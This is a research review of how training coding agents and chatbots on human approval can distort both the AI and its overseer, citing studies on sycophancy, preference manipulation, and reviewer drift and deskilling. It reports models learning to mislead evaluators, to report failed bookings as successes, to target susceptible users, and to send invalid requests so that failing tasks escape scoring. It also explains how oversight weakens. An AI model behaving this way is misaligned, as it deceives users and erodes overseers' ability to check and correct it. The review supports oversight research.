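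Kenton's procedure also misses a form of indirect influence. Kenton and colleagues describe two agents, the first of which has no direct effect on its own reward. Its choice affects the second agent's reward, and the second agent's choice affects the first's. The first agent might still gain by adopting a policy that leads the second to adopt a more favourable one. The procedure's assumptions exclude such strategies, so it doesn't identify the first as an agent. An AI that slowly lowered a reviewer's standards would work in much the same way. No single code change would unfairly win its own approval, but the policy as a whole would make later changes easier to get approved. To detect this, an analyst has to include several rounds of review in the model and let the AI's earlier work change the reviewer's standard.

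People are harder to experiment on than learning programs. The mathematics assumes that an experimenter can set every rule at will, hold the others still, and wait for everyone to finish adapting. A company can't make customers lose money to test whether its reviewer notices, and it can't return the reviewer to last year's habits to repeat the trial. It can tell the reviewer that the code will now handle payments, which Kenton and colleagues consider an advantage of testing people. But the reviewer may then read more carefully for a week because they think they are being watched.

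A reviewer who doesn't adapt may also be unable to, rather than unwilling. Rajcic and Søgaard warn against confusing the two, since a stone that can't move looks the same whether or not it "wants" cheese. Similarly, a reviewer who never sees customer complaints can't adjust their scores in response, whatever their goals. Before drawing any conclusion about goals, the company has to confirm that the reviewer knew about the change and had time to act on it.

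It is often easier to vary the AI's work than the reviewer's environment. MacGlashan's team did this with the dogs by giving different people different histories, keeping the final step the same, and comparing the feedback. A company could show the same code change to reviewers who had previously seen good or bad work from the agent, without putting any customer at risk. This would show whether the AI's history affects the verdict, but not whether the reviewer would respond to a change in what customers need. Practical tests on working reviewers, described in a later section, have to cover both.

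## How training fits the AI to its overseer

When a company trains a coding agent on a reviewer's verdicts, the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever got favourable verdicts. Better code usually gets them, but so can code whose faults are hard to see, or a style of work that slowly changes what the reviewer counts as good. Training rewards all three alike because it uses only the verdict. This can happen without the AI wanting to deceive anyone or even knowing that it has a reviewer.

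### Variation, selection and generalisation

Suppose the reviewer reports wrong totals on some invoices and adds, mistakenly, that the tax table is probably out of date. Given this request many times, the agent sometimes changes the tax table and sometimes explains that the fault is in the rounding. Training needs this variation because it works by making the higher-scoring kind of response more common. Each training update changes weights that the agent uses for every task, so the habit can generalise. If the reviewer scored a response highly because it agreed with them, the updated agent may agree with people about things no reviewer has ever judged.

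Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics of variation and selection. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false.) The usual kind of training maximises reward but penalises large departures from the starting model. Its ideal result is

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

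where ∝ means "in proportion to" and β measures how hard training pushes. To take invented figures, say the agent goes along with the reviewer's wrong guess 30 per cent of the time, and agreeing earns one point more than correcting. With β at 1, the share of agreeing responses rises to 54 per cent, and with β at 2 it rises to 76 per cent. An agent that had agreed only 1 per cent of the time would still be below 3 per cent at a β of 1. An AI that is already sure of the right answer gives training very little false agreement to select.

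In this account training amplifies a bias but doesn't create it, so the bias must come from the people who compared the outputs. Shapira and colleagues pair each agreeing response with each correcting one and average the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one. If the reward model can fit people's choices exactly, it gives agreeing responses a higher average score whenever this average is above zero. The average can be negative even when people choose agreement most of the time. Suppose they choose it 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the error is glaring. The average is then 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model gives correcting responses the higher average score.

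Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and produced 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. The same reward can therefore make an AI more honest on most questions and less honest on a large minority, and an average over all of them would hide the decline.

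They also suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the request also judges the answer, because people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. The code reviewer who guesses at a cause and then judges the repair is in that position.

Training can also favour behaviour that avoids evaluation. Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files and runs commands by sending requests to software tools. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid request. Jackson and colleagues describe how Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

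### When the AI can change what the person wants

Everything so far assumes that the reviewer's standards don't change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The standard model of an AI's decisions has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for what happens next, and one reward function that scores each step. The paper replaces this single function with a family of them, one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in, and lets the AI's actions change which state the person is in.

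Their simplest example has two states. At each step an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob begins by disliking such material and scores the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a believer, and he scores every later exposure at 100. If doing nothing earns 0, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps earns

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

The AI breaks even after two steps and gains from the third onwards. An AI that maximises Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him, even though he would initially have wanted it never to.

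The AI serves Bob just by leaving him alone. In an invented version with the code reviewer, the AI does some work either way. A careful reviewer scores a well-tested change at 6 and a quick, untested one at 2. After one quick change, the reviewer gets used to the speed and scores later quick changes at 9, but still scores well-tested ones at 6.

| What the agent does for ten changes | Total by the reviewer's scores at the time | Total by the reviewer's original scores |
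|---|---|---|
| Well-tested changes throughout | 60 | 60 |
| Quick changes throughout | 83 | 20 |

The agent earns more by changing the reviewer's standard than by meeting it. (No real reviewer would change after one example. Whether they change at all is a question for the next section.)

Bob's case is an instance of a general result that Carroll and colleagues prove for a class of two-state models in which the person, once influenced, can't change back. An AI that maximises ratings as people give them will influence the person if it looks far enough ahead and can earn a higher long-run average reward after influencing the person than it ever could without doing so.

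Making the AI short-sighted, so that it counts only the next step, would make it leave Bob alone. But it would also remove the AI's reason to avoid clickbait, because a misleading headline wins a click now and loses readers' trust later.

Nearly all the experiments below concern winning a verdict now rather than changing later standards. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show a clear increase in harmful behaviour compared with training over one or two steps. A reward loop could still gradually change standards without any AI that plans ahead, because each successor would learn from verdicts that earlier versions had already shifted. This is an inference from how the loop works, and no experiment described here has followed a real reviewer through it.

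### Why no choice of preferences is neutral

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of telling the AI whose preferences count, which is the obvious remedy, and find a flaw in each.

| Which preferences count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
| Those the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing |
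| Those the person started with | The AI may hold people to views they have good reason to drop |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help anyone towards better preferences, and may still gain from some harmful influence |
| Current ones, provided the AI leaves their development alone | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Current ones, counting only the next step | The AI ignores later harm and can do less |
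| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to make the moral judgement themselves |
| All of them, so that no possible version of the person ends up worse off than without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows a problem with going by the person's first wishes. A man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition encourages him into a life he dislikes and keeps him there.

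The numbers in the reviewer's case don't show that the original standard was the right one, even if that may seem obvious. If the first kind of work were called "the old convention" and the second "a better convention that takes some getting used to", the same table would describe a good teacher, and most people would want the reviewer's standard to change. Nothing in the formal model distinguishes the two cases, so somebody has to judge which changes in a person are legitimate.

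Carroll and colleagues tested eight rules on small examples, which doesn't prove that no rule could work. Still, whenever the earlier and later reviewer disagree, a rule that lets the AI act on the disagreement has to favour one of them, and the rule that protects both often favours leaving things as they are. Carroll and colleagues place ordinary training on human feedback closest to the second row, because people judge an output after it has affected them. A company that trains on its reviewer's latest verdicts is therefore choosing to favour the later reviewer, even if nobody discussed that choice.

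### When only a few users are susceptible

In 2024 Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations started from about 128,000 prompts in four settings, which were personal problems, bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics. The researchers trained the model on the ratings, collected new ratings of the result, and repeated the process. The model was almost entirely harmless at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging harmful behaviour when the user would reward it for doing so. In the booking setting, where users couldn't see software errors, it learned to report failed bookings as successful.

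Not everyone rewards an AI for encouraging them to do something harmful, so in the personal-problems setting the researchers made only a minority of users susceptible. Even when that minority was 2 per cent, the model learned to recognise them from background information and gave them harmful answers, while treating the other users properly.

Users who want encouragement rather than honesty get little protection from being a small share of the total. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of honest advice and the other 2 approve only of encouragement. An AI that is always honest earns 98 approvals, and one that always encourages earns 2. An AI that can tell the two groups apart and give each what it approves of earns all 100, so it loses no approval from the majority by exploiting the minority.

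This kind of behaviour is hard to detect from average scores. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 per cent of users susceptible. Adding safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Having another AI remove harmful-looking conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the false reports, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

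The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them susceptible. The experiment therefore shows how training on such users' ratings changes a model, but not how many real people would give such ratings. Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly. Williams and colleagues also note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. A coding agent that has worked with one reviewer for months, and keeps notes on what that reviewer prefers, is closer to the chatbot in the experiment than to a model judged by strangers.

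### Evaluators' accuracy before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people as overseers. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and gave 10 students who knew Python ten minutes to judge each program. They paid both groups, with more for correct judgements. The researchers could check every judgement because the questions had agreed answers and the programs had thorough tests. They compared judgements of a model's output before and after the model's reinforcement learning.

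| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' accuracy before | After | Wrong outputs they accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 57.1% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 59.2% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 68.7% | 54.3% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

A monitor's verdict tends to become less informative once it is used as a training reward. When Wen and colleagues trained models to win human approval, evaluators approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the outputs, though the outputs were barely more correct. The evaluators' judgements became less accurate, and on questions with two possible answers their accuracy was 41.5 per cent, which is worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain the decline, since the students who evaluated programs spent slightly longer on those from the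 trained model. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

Researchers disagree about how far these numbers support that tendency. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the code. It cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases, and it also cut off about a third of the programming problems. The reward model never saw the passages. When the model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can only make the model's answers sound more convincing.

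With these faults fixed and a newer model, training on the general reward raised the share of correct answers from 49 to 72 per cent. In the original setup, that share had stayed near 50 per cent while the reward kept rising.

Chandna and colleagues tested only this setting and didn't repeat the study with people. They attribute the original result to the missing text, but one of their own runs complicates that explanation. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, yet its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. The change of model, or one of their smaller fixes, may therefore explain part of the difference. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the 2024 figures show how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

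Their criticism helps in mapping a reward loop by suggesting where to look for problems. If neither the coding agent nor the reviewer has seen the rules for rounding payments, correct and incorrect changes look the same to both, and the verdict can depend only on things like the summary and the style. Giving both the rules lets correctness affect the verdict.

### Ratings from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update from a product with 500 million weekly users. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward and, according to OpenAI, changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more flattering. The ratings were a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they sometimes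 favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff had seen enough problems to rewrite the model's system prompt, and on Monday they began to restore the old version. They had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, but their required pre-release checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI later added such tests and said it would block a release over behavioural problems even if user trials looked good. Its account doesn't quantify how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

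A live experiment at Meta, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), isolates that effect better. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on a message. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users. Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with the 0.1 weight and by 28 per cent with the 0.3 weight.

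Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions trained on hearts, although the paper's opening summary says that training maintained both. Helpfulness fell further in the version that gave hearts more weight. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and too much of this training produced a chatbot that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!" The chatbot had learned to say goodbye because goodbyes accompanied approval, though they had no value of their own.

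Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28 per cent increase means roughly three more hearts for every 10,000 messages, while the change in tone can affect all 10,000. Similarly, a code reviewer who comments on few changes could affect all the code the AI writes if those comments strongly influence its training.

### Changing what training rewards

If biased ratings reward agreement, developers can reduce that reward with a penalty. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreeing with a false belief that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the invoice example, it is one point, equal to the advantage that agreement had, and it keeps the share of agreeing responses at 30 per cent rather than lowering it. The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and training could exploit the detector's mistakes just as it exploited the raters'. Shapira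 and colleagues haven't tested the penalty, though they report that earlier researchers reduced sycophancy with a similar one.

Another approach is to ask people for feedback later. *RLHS* (2025) trained Llama-2-7b, an older model, in a marketplace setting. With immediate feedback, users' satisfaction rose throughout training while the real benefit to them fell below zero, and the model learned to claim that products met requirements they didn't meet. When the feedback came after a simulation of what happened next, the model disclosed these shortcomings and the real benefit improved. For code, this would mean training on a verdict given after a month of use. The company would learn more slowly, and the person giving the verdict would still have spent that month working with the agent.

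*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) draws on the Bayesian Truth Serum to score answers. This method from economics rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

### Is the AI just learning what people like?

Some people would say that nothing has gone wrong if an AI trained on approval learns to give users the warm answers they like and reviewers the tidy code they like, and that it is patronising to call this manipulation. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later, which lends this view some support. Jackson and colleagues add that real users are harder to fool than simulated ones because they have work to finish. They write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it must improve the model.

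For some things the objection is right. Someone who prefers a cheerful tone has no other standard by which a cheerful tone could be wrong. But the dispute is about whether the reward captures what users want, and a rise in approvals can't settle that, because both sides expect it. The 28 per cent higher acceptance rate that Cursor reported for its Tab feature can't settle it either, for the same reason. Testing whether an AI serves people or only pleases them requires a second measure that training didn't reward.

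Correctness is the clearest such measure when a task has a right answer. Wen's evaluators were paid to find the right answer, so they had no wish to approve wrong ones, but they approved more wrong answers after the AI was trained. Meta's experiment used a helpfulness score based on expert raters' preferences as its second measure, which is weaker evidence because experts and users may want different things. Cursor tracked whether Composer's edits stayed in the code, and they did so 2.28 per cent more often after training on users' responses. This suggests that the training served users at least to some extent, although the measure may lose its value too if Cursor rewards edits for staying in.

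People's later judgement can also be useful if treated with care. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might leave people with false beliefs, make their value judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent personal messages drafted by the AI regretted it at once, and one wrote "it wasn't me".

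Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings may instead reflect a real wish to hand over some decisions. Regret is evidence against this explanation where it appears, but a lack of regret isn't evidence for it, because people whose judgement has worsened are poorly placed to report it. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs when the conversation ended.

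The software company can test this more easily than Anthropic can, because an invoice total is right or wrong regardless of what the reviewer thinks. It can give an agent and its successor the same tasks and compare their approvals and their errors in the totals. If the successor wins more approvals but makes just as many errors, training has taught it only what the reviewer tends to approve.

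## How repeated use changes the overseer

An AI can learn to win a reviewer's approval even if the reviewer never changes. But someone who reads the same agent's code every day for a year probably does change, in one or more of these ways:

- Drift: the reviewer's own judgement moves towards the AI's. After months of reading the agent's very long functions, the reviewer starts to think of that length as normal.
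- Inattention: the reviewer could still spot a fault but looks less carefully, because the agent seldom makes one.
- Loss of skill: the reviewer looks carefully but misses the fault, having written too little code lately to recognise it.

A team of reviewers can also change even if no individual reviewer does. If those who object most to the agent's work leave or lose the job, the remaining team agrees with it more than the original team did.

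Any of the four can raise the approval rate while the code stays the same or gets worse, so a company can't use its approval records to tell them apart. The evidence comes mostly from doctors and from people doing tasks online, so applying it to code reviewers is an inference. None of the studies below shows a closed loop, in which people judge an AI that has been retrained on their own earlier verdicts.

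### A bias that passes from people to an AI and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) comes closest to testing how repeated use changes the overseer. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image classifier trained on those 5,000 answers then answered "more sad" for 65 per cent of new sets.

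The classifier exaggerated the bias because it had learned from noisy answers. Suppose 53 per cent of the answers are "more sad" and nothing in the pictures helps to predict which ones. A classifier that outputs "more sad" 53 per cent of the time will match about 50.2 per cent of the answers (0.53² + 0.47²). One that always outputs "more sad" will match 53 per cent, so training favours it. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on random answers with this slight lean, it classified every set as more sad. When they trained it on correct answers with the same lean, its bias stayed at 3 per cent.

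Next, 50 new people judged 300 sets each. They gave an answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change their own. When the classifier disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33 per cent of the time. In a parallel experiment where the second opinion came from another person, the figure was 11 per cent. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong.

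Glickman and Sharot focused more on the answers people gave about each picture before seeing the classifier's answer. These initial answers showed no overall bias before the classifier was introduced. With the classifier, the share of "more sad" answers rose from 51 per cent in the first of six blocks to 61 per cent in the last. People had learned the classifier's bias and were applying it to pictures before they saw its answers. A rule that reviewers must decide before they read the agent's view would not prevent this drift.

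The bias did not grow when people saw other people's answers instead. It grew less, to about 55 per cent, both when the researchers told participants that the classifier was a person and when they presented human answers as an AI's. So the AI's more consistent bias and people's belief that they were dealing with an AI both contributed.

The experiment is a chain rather than a closed loop, because different people took part at each stage and nobody retrained the classifier on the last group's answers. Glickman and Sharot also didn't test how long the bias lasts once people stop working with the AI. A code reviewer has more than half a second and can run the code, so their judgement of whether it works should drift less. But they have little to go on when judging whether it is readable, except a sense of what code usually looks like.

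An AI can cause drift without offering an opinion. In another of their experiments, people saw images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed white men. When asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, they chose the white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the images and 38 per cent afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise. A reviewer who never reads the agent's explanations could therefore absorb its habits from the code.

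Drift can also improve judgement. Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what share of the dots in a moving cloud were moving to the right. When people worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. After they worked with one that overestimated the share by 25 points on average, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 at the start. In follow-up experiments with more trials, both effects grew over time. A reviewer who works with a very good agent may well become a better judge of code.

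People believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. A reviewer's sincere report that the agent hasn't changed their standards is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't.

### Flattery that changes a judgement and wins a better rating

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how flattery affects people's judgement of their own behaviour. In one experiment, 804 people imagined they had written an online forum post about a personal dispute. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI response that either took the writer's side or didn't. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with an AI instructed to support or criticise them.

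| Flattering AI compared with critical AI | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (scale of 1 to 7) | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to make amends (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Rating of the AI's responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

The version in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion about making amends.

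The size of these effects is hard to interpret. In the second experiment, the critical AI had instructions to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so the figures measure the difference between a flattering AI and a harshly critical one. The experiment had no comparison group without an AI, so the figures don't show how far flattery moved people from what they would have thought alone.

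The flattering responses that made people surer of themselves also got higher ratings, and the ratings matter more for oversight. People described the flattering AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. Cheng and colleagues argue that training on such ratings would produce more flattery, but they didn't train an AI on them, so they demonstrate only the AI's effect on people. Their participants also had a personal stake in the answer. A code reviewer usually has less of a stake, except when the agent has followed the reviewer's own suggestion and praises it in the summary.

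### Conversations in ordinary use

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude and found large differences between topics. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development.

That low figure is weak evidence about whether reviewers' judgement declines. The classification doesn't count technical help as a threat to a user's control over their own actions, so a reviewer who approved forty changes unread might not be counted at all. It also rates conversations one at a time, and a decline in judgement could take months.

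Sharma and colleagues describe a two-way process that runs within conversations rather than through training. In conversations with a moderate or severe risk of false beliefs, users typically looked for confirmation, the AI supplied it, and users built further claims on it. Most of these conversations became more extreme. The researchers only observed this process and did not measure anyone's judgement before or after it.

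### Attention when errors are rare

An overseer can reasonably read a better agent's work less carefully. The reviewer in the earlier illustration rejects 80 per cent of flawed changes and 5 per cent of sound ones. Suppose each review takes ten minutes.

| | One change in 10 is flawed | One change in 100 is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rejections per 100 changes | 8 | 0.8 |
| Mistaken rejections per 100 changes | 4.5 | about 5 |
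| Reading time for each fault caught | about 2 hours | about 21 hours |

With the better agent, about six out of seven rejections are mistakes, although the reviewer is as good as before. A reviewer who notices this will probably start to doubt their own objections and spend their review time on something else. The few remaining faults could still be serious, and the agent's record on familiar work may not hold for a new kind of task.

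*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how overseers change with repeated use. Many coding agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, which developers call approval fatigue. People are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty as an irony of automation: the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for when it fails.

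Some experimental evidence comes from medical imaging. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during an examination when an AI was helping to find growths, and a study in which doctors detected breast cancer less well when they expected AI support. Both studies describe a one-way effect of the AI on the doctor.

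### Skill and the colonoscopy studies

The study by Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known evidence that people lose a skill by using AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the large bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctor decides what they are. Four Polish clinics introduced the AI in late 2021 and switched it on only on certain days. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the AI in about the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

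Before they started using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which allowed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the AI. Doctors may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each search took. Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before it was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. Whatever reduced detection may have affected examinations both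 with and without the AI, as a heavier workload would.

Earlier trials usually found that AI raises detection, but Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of this gain may be an illusion because AI had already made the doctors in the comparison group worse at working alone.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. To rule out other changes over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same argument, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, and half waited for it even when the AI was not in use. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors become less motivated and less focused, which also fits inattention better than loss of skill.

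Newer studies have not found a loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is simpler than counting those with adenomas.

| Share of patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
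|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using it were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure, for adenomas, was 0.70. The Norwegian result is therefore consistent with a small loss, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. If this was because they paid it little attention, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

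Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may fade after doctors stop using it. But Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that kept AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

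The doctors' decisions did not retrain the AI in any of these studies, so the studies test only the AI's effect on the doctors. The doctors also kept practising the visual search task throughout. A code reviewer who has stopped writing code gets less practice and could lose more skill.

Not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. A reviewer can likewise forget the exact spelling of commands without harm. Losing the ability to predict what a piece of code will do does matter, because the overseer can then check the agent only by asking it.

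### When the people who disagree leave

Suppose a company has ten reviewers who share the work equally. Five approve 95 per cent of the agent's changes and five approve 75 per cent, so the average is 85 per cent. The stricter five tire of arguing and move to other teams, and the company replaces them with people who approve 95 per cent. The overall approval rate rises by ten percentage points, even though no individual reviewer has become more lenient.

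Reviewers also agree more often. If they decide independently, the chance that two of them give the same verdict on a change rises from about 74 to just over 90 per cent. A manager could easily take this as a sign that the team has settled on a clear standard. A company that drops raters who often disagree with their colleagues would deliberately produce the same result. Whether the code gets worse depends on which reviewers were right, since the strict ones may have been rejecting good work.

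None of the studies here measured this effect in a team of overseers, but it complicates the evidence for the other three. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe risks became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether users had changed or different users had started leaving ratings. Budzyń and colleagues avoided part of this problem by leaving out doctors who hadn't worked in both periods. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers have drifted also has to compare the same people over time.

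Users whose ratings train chatbots may often leave, because people who dislike a product usually stop using it. Participants in Cheng's experiments said they would be more likely to return to the flattering AI. If they did return, a flattering product would gradually collect ratings from people who like flattery. Cheng and colleagues measured only intentions, so this remains a guess.

### Does overseeing an AI wear down the overseer?

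Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce more plans, actions and explanations than anyone can follow, so with repeated use overseers tire, pay less attention and lose practice. A tired overseer approves whatever reads fluently. If the company counts those approvals as successes and trains on them, the AI learns to write confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which further discourage scrutiny.

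This is a position paper with no new data, and the support for its claims is uneven. The claim that overseers become tired and inattentive is based on decades of automation research, as well as interviews and developers' own complaints. The claim that they lose skill is based partly on early findings, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, which is only distantly related to failing to notice a bug. The paper supports the last step, in which training on poor approvals makes the AI harder to oversee, with an argument and calls the loop "potential".

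Much of its evidence also concerns people who use AI for their own work, and Mitchell and colleagues say they focus on people who are both users and overseers. That includes a developer who delegates a task and then approves the result, but not a reviewer who checks the agent's code and still writes their own. Such a reviewer may keep more of the skill.

One objection they consider is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is already running. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The reply is reasonable, but the Norwegian results show that using AI doesn't always lead to a loss of ability. Settling the matter would require following the same overseers through several rounds of training on their own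 verdicts, with an independent measure of quality.

### Which changes make the pair more like one agent

Drift does the most to bring the reviewer's and the agent's standards together. If the reviewer adopts the agent's idea of good code while training fits the agent to the reviewer's verdicts, the two may settle on one standard. What they then pursue depends on whether anything outside the pair keeps that standard in line with quality. With an accurate agent and regular reports on how the code performs, they could pursue sound code better than either did before. Otherwise the reviewer may become an absorbed overseer, whose verdicts depend on what the AI does to win approval and no longer on the quality of the outcome.

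A team can change in the same way when people leave, even if the remaining members stay the same. As the earlier simulation of voting countries suggested, a company that assigns each change to a random reviewer is hard to treat as one agent while its reviewers disagree. Once the dissenters leave, it hardly matters who reviews a change, and the team and the AI become easier to predict as a single system.

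Loss of skill by itself only makes the overseer weaker. A reviewer who can't tell good code from bad gives verdicts that are close to random, which don't push the agent in any particular direction. But the experiment with faces showed that a learner can exaggerate a slight bias most when the answers are noisiest. A reviewer who has lost the skill and mildly prefers short changes might train an agent to leave out necessary code.

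For training, the verdicts of a reviewer who skims may be worse than those of one who has stopped reading and approves everything. Approving everything gives every response the same score, and when training compares each response with the average of its group, the agent learns nothing from identical scores. The company then has an agent with no overseer, which is dangerous but isn't a joint agent. A reviewer who skims still responds to things the agent can control, such as the length of a code change or the confidence of its summary, but responds much less to whether the code works.

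## How to detect an overseer who no longer checks independently

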